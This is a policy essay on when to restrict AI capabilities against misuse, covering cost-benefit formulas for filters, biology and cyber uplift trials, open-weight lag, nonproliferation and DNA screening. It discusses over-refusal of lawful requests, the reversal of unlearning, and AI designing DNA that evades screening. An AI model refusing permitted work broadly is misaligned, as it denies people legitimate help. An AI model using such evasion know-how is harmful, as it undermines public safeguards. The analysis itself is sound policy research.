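In a romance scam, a criminal courts somebody online and then asks for money. AI is well suited to the courting. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI had this advantage only when people believed they were talking to a human, which is what a scammer tells them. The paper warns that criminals could use this ability to steal data or exploit people.

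Romance scams are easier to identify after the fact, which favours punishment. A scammer and a shy suitor can both ask a chatbot for a tender reply to a widow, and they can be told apart only once the scammer invents a hospital bill. The available penalties are also adequate, since several years in prison is a substantial punishment for most frauds. The main argument for prevention is that scammers are often abroad and likely to escape punishment.

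But even if prevention is necessary, it doesn't have to involve restricting the model. A bank that sees a retired customer send $20,000 to a new foreign account has much better evidence of fraud than an AI company that sees a love letter. The bank can also delay the payment while it asks questions. Prevention at the bank probably stops more fraud for each honest person it inconveniences than restricting the model would.

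The case for restricting a capability in advance is stronger when it could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Very few people have a lawful need for instructions on making a nerve agent, so uncertainty about a particular user's purpose matters less. Government specialists also probably know better than most users which steps are hard for an amateur. The police would put enormous effort into identifying the attacker and might well succeed, but that would not undo the deaths, and no punishment would be proportionate to the harm. Because few subjects are this dangerous, a restriction can leave most users unaffected. Shavell similarly concluded in his work on accidents that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

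Restricting the model is only one way to prevent misuse in advance. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene against biological misuse. Companies that make DNA to order can see both the sequence and the customer, so they can stop a dangerous order and report it to the police. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on this full-time. Better screening would reduce how much protection a model restriction adds, but it would not prevent chemical attacks.

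### Putting numbers on the tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell try to turn such judgements into a calculation. Their Misuse-Use Tradeoff multiplies two numbers. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of lawful use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of lawful uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a lawful use)

The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction separates the two:

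Targetedness Ratio = (percentage of misuses caught ÷ percentage of lawful uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the lawful uses)

The last part of the second formula matters because refusing a request doesn't always keep the person from getting the answer. A criminal may find it in a library, and a researcher may get it ten minutes later after showing identification. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm the restriction prevents divided by the lawful value it destroys. If this is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm.

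In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and Hazell mistakenly describe the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm from misuse, which is the inverse of their formula. If a filter removes 90% of the harm and 1% of the lawful value, the formula gives 90 and the wording gives 1/90. They must have meant the formula, because elsewhere they treat a high ratio as desirable, and under the wording a more accurate filter would get a lower score.

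Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones, so it stops 9 misuses and about 10,000 lawful requests. Although the filter sounds accurate, more than 99.9% of the requests it blocks are lawful.

Suppose each blocked lawful request costs its user $5 in lost time or work, for a total of about $50,000. That is roughly $5,600 for each of the 9 misuses stopped, so the filter is worthwhile only if those misuses would have done more than that much harm on average.

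| Malicious request | Expected harm per request | Harm prevented | Lawful value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraud, with a 5% chance of taking $2,000 | $100 | $900 | $50,000 | 0.02 |
| Break-even case | $5,600 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Attack, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people | $1 million | $9 million | $50,000 | 180 |

The last row values each death at $10 million. The same filter is well worth using to prevent mass death but not petty fraud. For larger frauds, it depends on the odds. If a successful scam takes $40,000, the filter is worth using when each malicious request it stops had more than a 14% chance of leading to one.

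The table makes the filter look too good in one respect, because it uses the same frequency for would-be mass murderers as for petty fraudsters. If there were only 10 would-be mass murderers in a billion requests, the filter would still stop 9 misuses and prevent $9 million of expected harm, but it would now block about 10 million lawful requests, at a cost of $50 million. The ratio of harm prevented to cost would fall to 0.18, so the filter would no longer be worthwhile.

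A restriction becomes worthwhile again if it is narrow. A filter that looked only for a few kinds of weapon instructions might wrongly block 0.01% of lawful requests, or about 100,000. The cost would be $500,000 and the result would be 18. Rare catastrophes can justify a precise restriction much more easily than a general one.

What people do after a refusal can matter just as much. In the original example, if six of the nine blocked criminals found equivalent help elsewhere, the filter would prevent only three misuses and the break-even harm would triple to about $16,700. It is therefore essential to measure how much a model adds to what criminals can already get. If lawful users could clear a refusal with a quick check that took 50 cents' worth of their time, the break-even harm would fall from $5,600 to about $560.

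The formula shouldn't be the only test. It leaves out the cost of building and running the restriction, and the loss of privacy when a company inspects messages. The ratio can also favor the worse of two measures. A filter that prevents $9 million of harm and destroys $50,000 of lawful value scores 180. One that prevents $10 million and destroys $500,000 scores 20, but it leaves society $550,000 better off than the first.

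Some effects of restrictions are indirect and hard to measure. Anderljung and Hazell point out that denying academics access to the strongest models would make it harder for society to find out what those models can do. Preventing misuse can also have wider benefits. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it, which would make email much less useful.

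### When do Anderljung and Hazell favour restrictions?

Since the numbers are rarely available, they also give three conditions that favour restricting a capability: measures later in the Misuse Chain don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Restricting a capability in advance makes sense when defence and retaliation aren't enough. Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because countries can't reliably defend themselves against a nuclear attack, and nobody wants to depend on retaliation. Restriction can also make sense when the potential harm is large. Some tools do more harm than good overall, as Anderljung and Hazell think is true of DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove clothing from photographs of people. A blunt restriction is fine in such cases because there is little good use to protect. When a tool is valuable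 overall but could do something terrible, it is worth spending a lot of money on a precise restriction.

The 2023 paper joins the three conditions with "and", but *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of it by Anderljung and Hazell, says that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. Few restrictions on general-purpose chatbots will qualify if all three conditions are necessary, whereas almost any restriction could qualify if one is enough, since somebody can nearly always argue that the police are not catching enough offenders. The stricter version is more useful as a guide to legislation.

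Anderljung and Hazell published a journal version with Moritz von Knebel in 2025. It keeps the three conditions and adds DNA screening as an example of restricting something other than AI.

They apply the framework to three cases, and restrictions on the model itself come out best in the first.

In 2021, researchers took MegaSyn, an AI system for designing drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. Within hours, the system, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending every possible target against poison is very difficult, and punishment comes too late. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest offering such models only through a provider's servers, with a filter that blocks compounds above a certain toxicity and an approval process for researchers who work on antidotes. The provider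 could also log each user's requests.

The case has a weakness. The researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so someone else could build another. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can do this is still worthwhile, but they think controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis companies probably matter more.

Prompt filters for harmful images work poorly. They miss "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", which produces an image that looks violent, and may block an innocent request that mentions breast stroke. Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to catch many more lawful requests than harmful ones. The two researchers prefer to have the model add an invisible mark to each image, which helps social media companies detect it and may help the police trace it. Adding the mark is still an intervention on the model, but it blocks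 almost no lawful use.

Spear phishers pose as a trusted source and write to a particular person to trick them into revealing passwords or other sensitive information. In 2018, researchers built a system called SNAP_R that wrote such messages on Twitter. In a small experiment, it worked much faster than a human and persuaded people to click about as often. But a good phishing email looks like an ordinary business email, so a model that refused to write one would also refuse a lot of marketing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* describes the harmfulness of these models as "often highly contextual".

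Anderljung and Hazell would instead have providers investigate accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious text. They think email filters may be the most effective measure, since they can check whether a sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts. These filters work without detecting whether AI wrote the message. This is an advantage because the detector OpenAI had released at the time caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. With those error rates, the misuse filter in the example above would be worthwhile only if each misuse did more than about $173,000 of harm.

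Even supporters of restrictions often recommend something else, because limits on a capability tend to block legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A company that bans all text about violence, for instance, also stops people from using its model to analyse a violent novel. The exceptions that Anderljung and Hazell find outside AI are mostly narrow restrictions. Some commercial drones, for example, have software that makes them hover when they reach a prohibited area but lets them fly normally everywhere else.

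### What if the harm estimate is only a guess?

The main objection to restricting a capability in advance is that the harm a restriction causes is much easier to observe than the harm it prevents. TDWI's *What Dual Use Means for AI Development* (2026) notes that a researcher who can't get an answer loses working time immediately, while the harm that the refusal prevents is speculative. *Virologist Opinions*, a 2025 article on AI and risky biological research, warns that relying only on the theoretical potential for misuse may overestimate the risk. Badly designed rules could then hold back useful science without making anyone much safer.

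Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this test to justify almost any restriction. In the first example, with a million requests and 10 malicious ones, a filter that wrongly blocked half of all lawful requests would raise the cost to $2.5 million, or about $278,000 for each misuse stopped. Yet if the feared attack would kill 1,000 people, the filter would still pass whenever each malicious request had more than a 1 in 36,000 chance of causing it. If the attack would kill a million, a chance of 1 in 36 million would be enough, and nobody can tell from evidence whether the real chance is above or below that.

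This is a serious objection to using the formula mechanically, but it doesn't show that governments should leave models alone. Leaving them alone also relies on a guess that the chance of disaster is low enough to accept. Estimates of the harm from restriction can be large and speculative too. Half a million blocked requests might include some from people developing a vaccine, and a small chance of delaying a vaccine that would save a million lives matters as much as the same chance of preventing an attack that would kill a million. A calculation that includes unlikely harms from misuse but values every lawful request at $5 is biased towards restriction.

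Testing can replace some of the guesswork in deciding whether to restrict a capability in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers test models on tasks closely related to the abilities someone would need to cause severe harm. If a model does badly, the developer has evidence that it lacks the ability. If it does well, the developer would have to add safeguards and make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk of misuse is tolerably low.

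Basing a restriction on tests of the model would tie it to something people can observe, but such tests are better at showing that a model is harmless than at showing how dangerous it is. A model that answers difficult virology questions may still not enable an amateur to do the laboratory work, and no test of a model measures how many people want to commit mass murder. Anderljung and Hazell call for empirical estimates of the tradeoff between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use, including for filters on chatbots. They also argue that filters, like speed cameras, often work best when their details are secret. Secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a restriction's benefits justify the burden on them.

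Another reply is to design restrictions that burden lawful users less. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a finer-grained form of trusted access, in which a system sorts the content a model generates into risk categories and checks whether the user has the verification needed for that category. Someone asking about cookery would never notice the system. The title is too optimistic, because a verified person can still misuse an answer, and an unverified student may have a good reason to ask. Still, when a restriction burdens lawful users less, a government doesn't have to assume as much speculative harm before it acts.

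It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. If a provider finds that a filter on its hosted model blocks too much, it can loosen the filter the next day, although that won't recover the work people lost in the meantime. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't take it back, even if severe misuse follows. When the estimates are very uncertain, that is a reason to ask for more evidence of safety before releasing an open-weight model than before launching a hosted one.

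## Does restricting a model keep the capability from people who would misuse it?

A restriction prevents little harm if the people it blocks can get equivalent help elsewhere. The main substitutes are other AI models and sources that predate chatbots, such as textbooks, scientific papers, instructional videos and online forums.

### Measuring what a model adds

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model over what other available sources would give. Researchers measure it in controlled trials by giving two groups the same task and internet access, and giving one group a model as well. For example, in several Anthropic trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude.

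The result gives a rough idea of what a restriction could achieve. Suppose 6% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 9% succeed with a model. The uplift ratio is 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. A perfect restriction would bring the success rate back down to 6%, so it would prevent a third of the successes. In general:

Share of successes prevented = 1 − (1 ÷ uplift ratio)

If the ratio is 1, restricting the model achieves nothing. If it is 4, a perfect restriction prevents three quarters of the successes. The formula assumes that the same number of people try with or without the model. A model might also encourage people who would otherwise never have started, in which case a restriction would prevent more than the formula suggests. Trials can't easily measure this, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

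The ratio also doesn't measure how likely success is to begin with. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves a very small chance, though that may matter a great deal if success means an epidemic.

### Supplying facts

A model can supply facts, coach a person through a task, or do the task itself. Older sources are a good substitute for a model that supplies facts. They are a worse substitute for one that coaches, since a textbook can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, and they can't do the task at all. So the claim that "it's all on the internet anyway" may be right about facts but wrong about the other two kinds of help.

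The early biology trials mostly tested planning on paper, where facts matter most. RAND, a US research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a chatbot too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the model improved their accuracy mildly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

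These trials are a large part of the evidence that chatbots add little to what a search engine provides. They were reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams would detect only a large effect.

Newer models do much better on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity. Some worked with the internet alone, and others could also use several leading models from 2025. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could grade accuracy directly.

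| Average score | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall. That figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The comparison with experts also favors the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The effect is still large, and it's hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what a search would find.

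The last row of the table is the exception. For that task the researchers gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the paper turned a search for the right literature into an exercise in reading it. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding and selecting the right source, and someone who already has the source gains much less. (The task had other problems. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.)

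The models' safeguards didn't seem to hinder participants much. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, but their detailed results show only that 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty. Some of those people may not have mentioned a refusal, and many of the questions were ordinary biology that a provider might have no reason to block.

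### Coaching a beginner in the laboratory

The best evidence on coaching comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

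The researchers gave the 153 participants goals and a stocked laboratory but didn't teach them the techniques, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without restrictions.

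Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

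Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks and estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. By the formula above, a perfect restriction would have prevented about 30% of successes at the central estimate and about 62% at the top of the range.

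This trial doesn't rule out that models help, and it is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but only nine people finished in total. With so few, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

In the trial, both groups also rated an older source, YouTube, as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if the difficult part of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the know-how people learn by watching and doing, because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

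But another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to re-examine the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a DNA assembly task that began with choosing materials, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

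But according to the notebooks, many people had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, compared with 21% overall. The higher figure probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with the right materials and method, since the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. Even so, the models' mistakes explain part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of them. They expect more uplift in a new trial, but that depends on whether better advice leads beginners to do better work.

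Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with other SecureBio scientists in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise. But the participants had limited hours and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker might work longer and find help.

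### Doing the work

If the model does the work, the user's skill matters less. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on laboratory-related work such as designing DNA fragments and programming robots. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA.

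Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices didn't know which answers to trust. A trial that measures how well novices do with a model's help may therefore underestimate what someone could achieve by handing the model the whole task.

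Older sources offer no real substitute for a model that can carry out tasks, so the case for restricting a model is stronger than it was when models only answered questions. But the physical laboratory work still has to be done. A person who wants a robot to do it needs access to a laboratory that has one, and the laboratory's owner may notice what they are making.

### What developers found in 2026

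AI companies run their own trials before releasing a model, and their 2026 reports focus more on people with training. In April, Anthropic published the results of a virology trial with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Participants with the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their written protocols, compared with 6.6 for those with an older Claude model, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report. Published summaries give different scores for the internet-only group, but in all of them it scored well below the group with Mythos Preview.

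Anthropic judged that a version of the later Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist rated it 0, and nobody rated it 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also asked some of its scientifically trained staff to try the exercise. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers found significant gaps and rated the plans only marginally feasible.

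In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to work on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using AI. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without Mythos 5.1. In November, participants in a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 mostly said the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report, in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model. But none of the submissions so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

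These last exercises are weaker evidence than the trials with a control group, because every team had a model. People's impressions of how much a model helps aren't very reliable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that it helped.

Anthropic says it is difficult to know whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies safeguards as if the answer were yes. In an outside review of that assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR asks for more tests with human participants and for independent assessments of the risk. Turner (2026), a data scientist who spent years in biodefence, is also concerned in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*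 with how far such tests fall short of estimating actual danger.

Another company, Reflection, compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already get. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned a hypothetical project with Beam and another ten did so with Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Beam, since withholding it achieves little if Kimi K3 is equally helpful. But the trial was too small to find a significant difference. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, though establishing that would require a third group that used neither model.

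The biology trials show large uplift on written tasks, modest and uncertain uplift for beginners in the lab with models from 2025, and some uplift for trained people with models from 2026. This pattern complicates the arguments both for and against restrictions. Trained people may gain more because they can ask better questions and catch the model's mistakes, but they are also the most likely to have a lawful reason to ask.

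### Hacking with a weak model and expert tools

A person may be able to carry out computer attacks with a weak model and some good tools instead of a strong model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues tested this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, which first appeared in May 2026. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate security flaws and gave it to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

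Working alone, the model identified two of the nine flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws. The researchers then put the same model in a system with hand-built parts, including a search for suspicious code patterns, prepared test inputs, and a crash detector. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the added parts. The researchers credited the model with finding only one flaw, which another part of the system had already found. They had also revised the system through five versions using the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. They acknowledge this and rely on the gap between the two results, nine flaws found against none.

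Riegler and colleagues infer that hacking ability belongs to a whole system, meaning a model plus its tools and instructions, and that restricting access to a model is "necessary but not sufficient". They want the people who assemble such systems to have a duty to assess what the systems can do, though they don't claim that criminals would comply. The duty would fall on people who test models or rely on the results, so that governments don't restrict a model for an ability that came mostly from the rest of the system.

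In one study, the same model's success rate on a set of tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the system around it. The study also found that an open-weight model inside an automatically designed system could find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The search used 192 specialised processors for a week, which is expensive, but a government or a large criminal group could easily afford it.

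The experiment can also support restrictions. A person with no expertise and only the small model found nothing they could use, so losing access to a stronger model is a real obstacle for them. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy on AI hacking targets governments and organised criminals, who have experts, and that anyone can use tools once somebody publishes them. The second point is stronger, because the amateurs Bowne warned the House committee about matter too. How long restrictions hold amateurs back depends on how easy the published tools are to use. The experiment didn't vary the size of the model, so it can't show how much a stronger model would achieve without help.

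From 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April the institute reported that another developer's model had completed it in 2 of 10. Anthropic's restriction couldn't have kept the ability scarce for long once a competitor had it. A law that bound every developer in a country would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

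### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that hosts a competing model can at least refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model of equal ability would let anyone get around the restriction permanently. A restriction on hosted models alone can therefore work only for as long as open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones.

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the delay at less than a year in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* and said it had shrunk over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review backed by about 30 countries, gave a similar figure in February 2026. By October 2026 the common rule of thumb was six months to a year, according to *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a paper by physicists deciding which models to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the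 Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also described the gap as narrow and reported no sign that hosted models were increasing their lead.

These estimates are for general ability, and the delay can be shorter or longer for a particular task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on work that cyber defenders do, such as writing rules to detect an attack. The best open-weight model and the best closed model differed by at most 0.04 on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the typical closed model and the typical open-weight model was larger, but a criminal can download the best open-weight one. The comparison may understate the gap between the best models, because several of the leading closed models in it were versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had replaced at the top of its range in September.

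The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6 Astra, reached OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. If the usual delay of six months to a year holds, people will be able to download a model of similar ability between about March and September 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and developers might decide not to release such a model. But no single government controls that decision. Chinese companies have become especially important providers of open-weight models, so an American or European law against releasing one would leave some of the best alternatives available.

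After a model's release, websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this makes the model harder to find and may stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on.

### Nonproliferation and the adaptation buffer

The fullest case for lasting restrictions comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They borrow the idea of nonproliferation from nuclear weapons policy. They argue that AI will probably make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, and that some terrorists would try. In their view, society can't reliably stop these attacks, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people, so the only adequate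 response is to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three ways to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models against theft and release, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping attackers. These measures support each other. Someone who steals a hosted model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so the parameters need guarding too. But guarding them is of little use if a would-be thief can cheaply train another model.

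In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts nearly all of the premises but rejects the conclusion. She objects that while the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive to build, a model with any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, because developers find more efficient methods and chips improve. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

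Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls by three quarters every year, to $25 million after one year, about $6 million after two, and about $100,000 after five. A government that at first had to watch a handful of companies would then have to watch almost anyone with some money and a few good chips. The rate is invented, but the same problem would arise at other rates. Falling costs are also a problem for a fixed training threshold like SB 1047's, which might have caught the first model with a dangerous ability but missed a later one that acquired it with fewer calculations.

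Toner imagines what nuclear policy would look like if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could control large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation has been feasible because the amount needed hasn't shrunk like this. Toner writes that an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A serious attempt to keep such capabilities from spreading would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

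She proposes to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which the public knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing for computer attacks could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and getting the best models to people who write defensive software. For biology, it could include better disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many related viruses.

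Restrictions still have a role in Toner's plan, because they lengthen the buffer. She supports keeping the newest models private for months or years before equivalents become freely available. She thinks many advocates of nonproliferation have such a delay in mind and would sound more credible if they said so. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether restrictions should be meant to last indefinitely, and how much surveillance people should accept to make them last.

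The answer depends on how fast society can adapt. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, so six months is useful even if hospitals and small utilities are slow to install the repair. Vaccines and stockpiles can take years. If an attack remains much easier than any defence, a buffer of a year only postpones the disaster, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more persuasive in arguing that someone must keep the ability scarce. But the cost keeps falling even when defence is difficult. Toner admits that her approach might fail too, especially if AI improves very quickly or someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

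One reply is that defenders will always have better models than attackers, since the best ones stay private for a while. Toner thinks this lead will help in some cases, such as using a new model to find flaws before attackers can find them with an older one. It helps less when the obstacle is physical, as with a vaccine that a model can design but can't manufacture or deliver.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

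Determined users can evade the filters on hosted models. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to get around, and it is one of the few restrictions that could still work after a model's weights are released.

Bengio and colleagues describe the early results of filtering training data as promising. Filtering seems to work better against complicated abilities, such as helping with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That is probably because a model needs a lot of specialised material to learn complicated abilities but can pick up simple ones almost anywhere. The effects of filtering also seem to last longer than those of "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. Others have reversed unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

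Training datasets are so large that a developer can't be sure of filtering out all the dangerous material. Some abilities are also too useful to remove. A model that can write and repair software well has learned much of what it needs to attack software, so filtering is better suited to a few narrow topics in biology or chemistry than to hacking.

A filtered model may lack the information in a scientific paper, but a user can give it the paper or let it search the internet. The user then has to find the right document and recognise that it matters. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to benefit most from a model at this step, so filtering might take more help away from beginners than from specialists. Filtering also works only if the developers of all the strongest open-weight models do it, because an attacker can choose the least filtered one.

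### Screening orders for DNA

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got their materials from a stocked laboratory. Someone who wanted to make a virus at home would have to buy them. Governments can control those purchases without restricting what models can do or what anyone may say, and the controls work the same way whether the buyer learned the method from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a library.

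The most discussed example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, asks why the customer needs the material. Most orders match nothing dangerous and go ahead. A legitimate researcher who orders a restricted sequence has to provide some evidence, but can still read, ask questions and publish freely. This is a much smaller burden than filtering every conversation about biology.

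Toner lists screening as one way to use an adaptation buffer and mentions the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. A voluntary system is weak because screening protects the public only as well as the least careful supplier carries it out. In September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed to gaps in screening, after Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Those scientists already had laboratory skills, so control over materials matters more for them.

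AI may also make screening harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on a test of designing DNA that gets past screening. In Anthropic's results, however, Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Companies that screen DNA orders could use AI to find weaknesses in their screening before criminals do, but they would need a model that doesn't refuse to help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers such a model, a less restricted version of its public one, to vetted organisations in biomedical research.

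## How much lawful use do restrictions and criminal laws suppress?

Any rule that makes misuse harder will also affect some people who have done nothing wrong. Restrictions on a model lead it to refuse some legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. A criminal law can cover legitimate work by mistake, and it can deter people from doing things it doesn't forbid. Researchers have measured over-refusal much more thoroughly than the side effects of criminal law.

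### Testing for over-refusal

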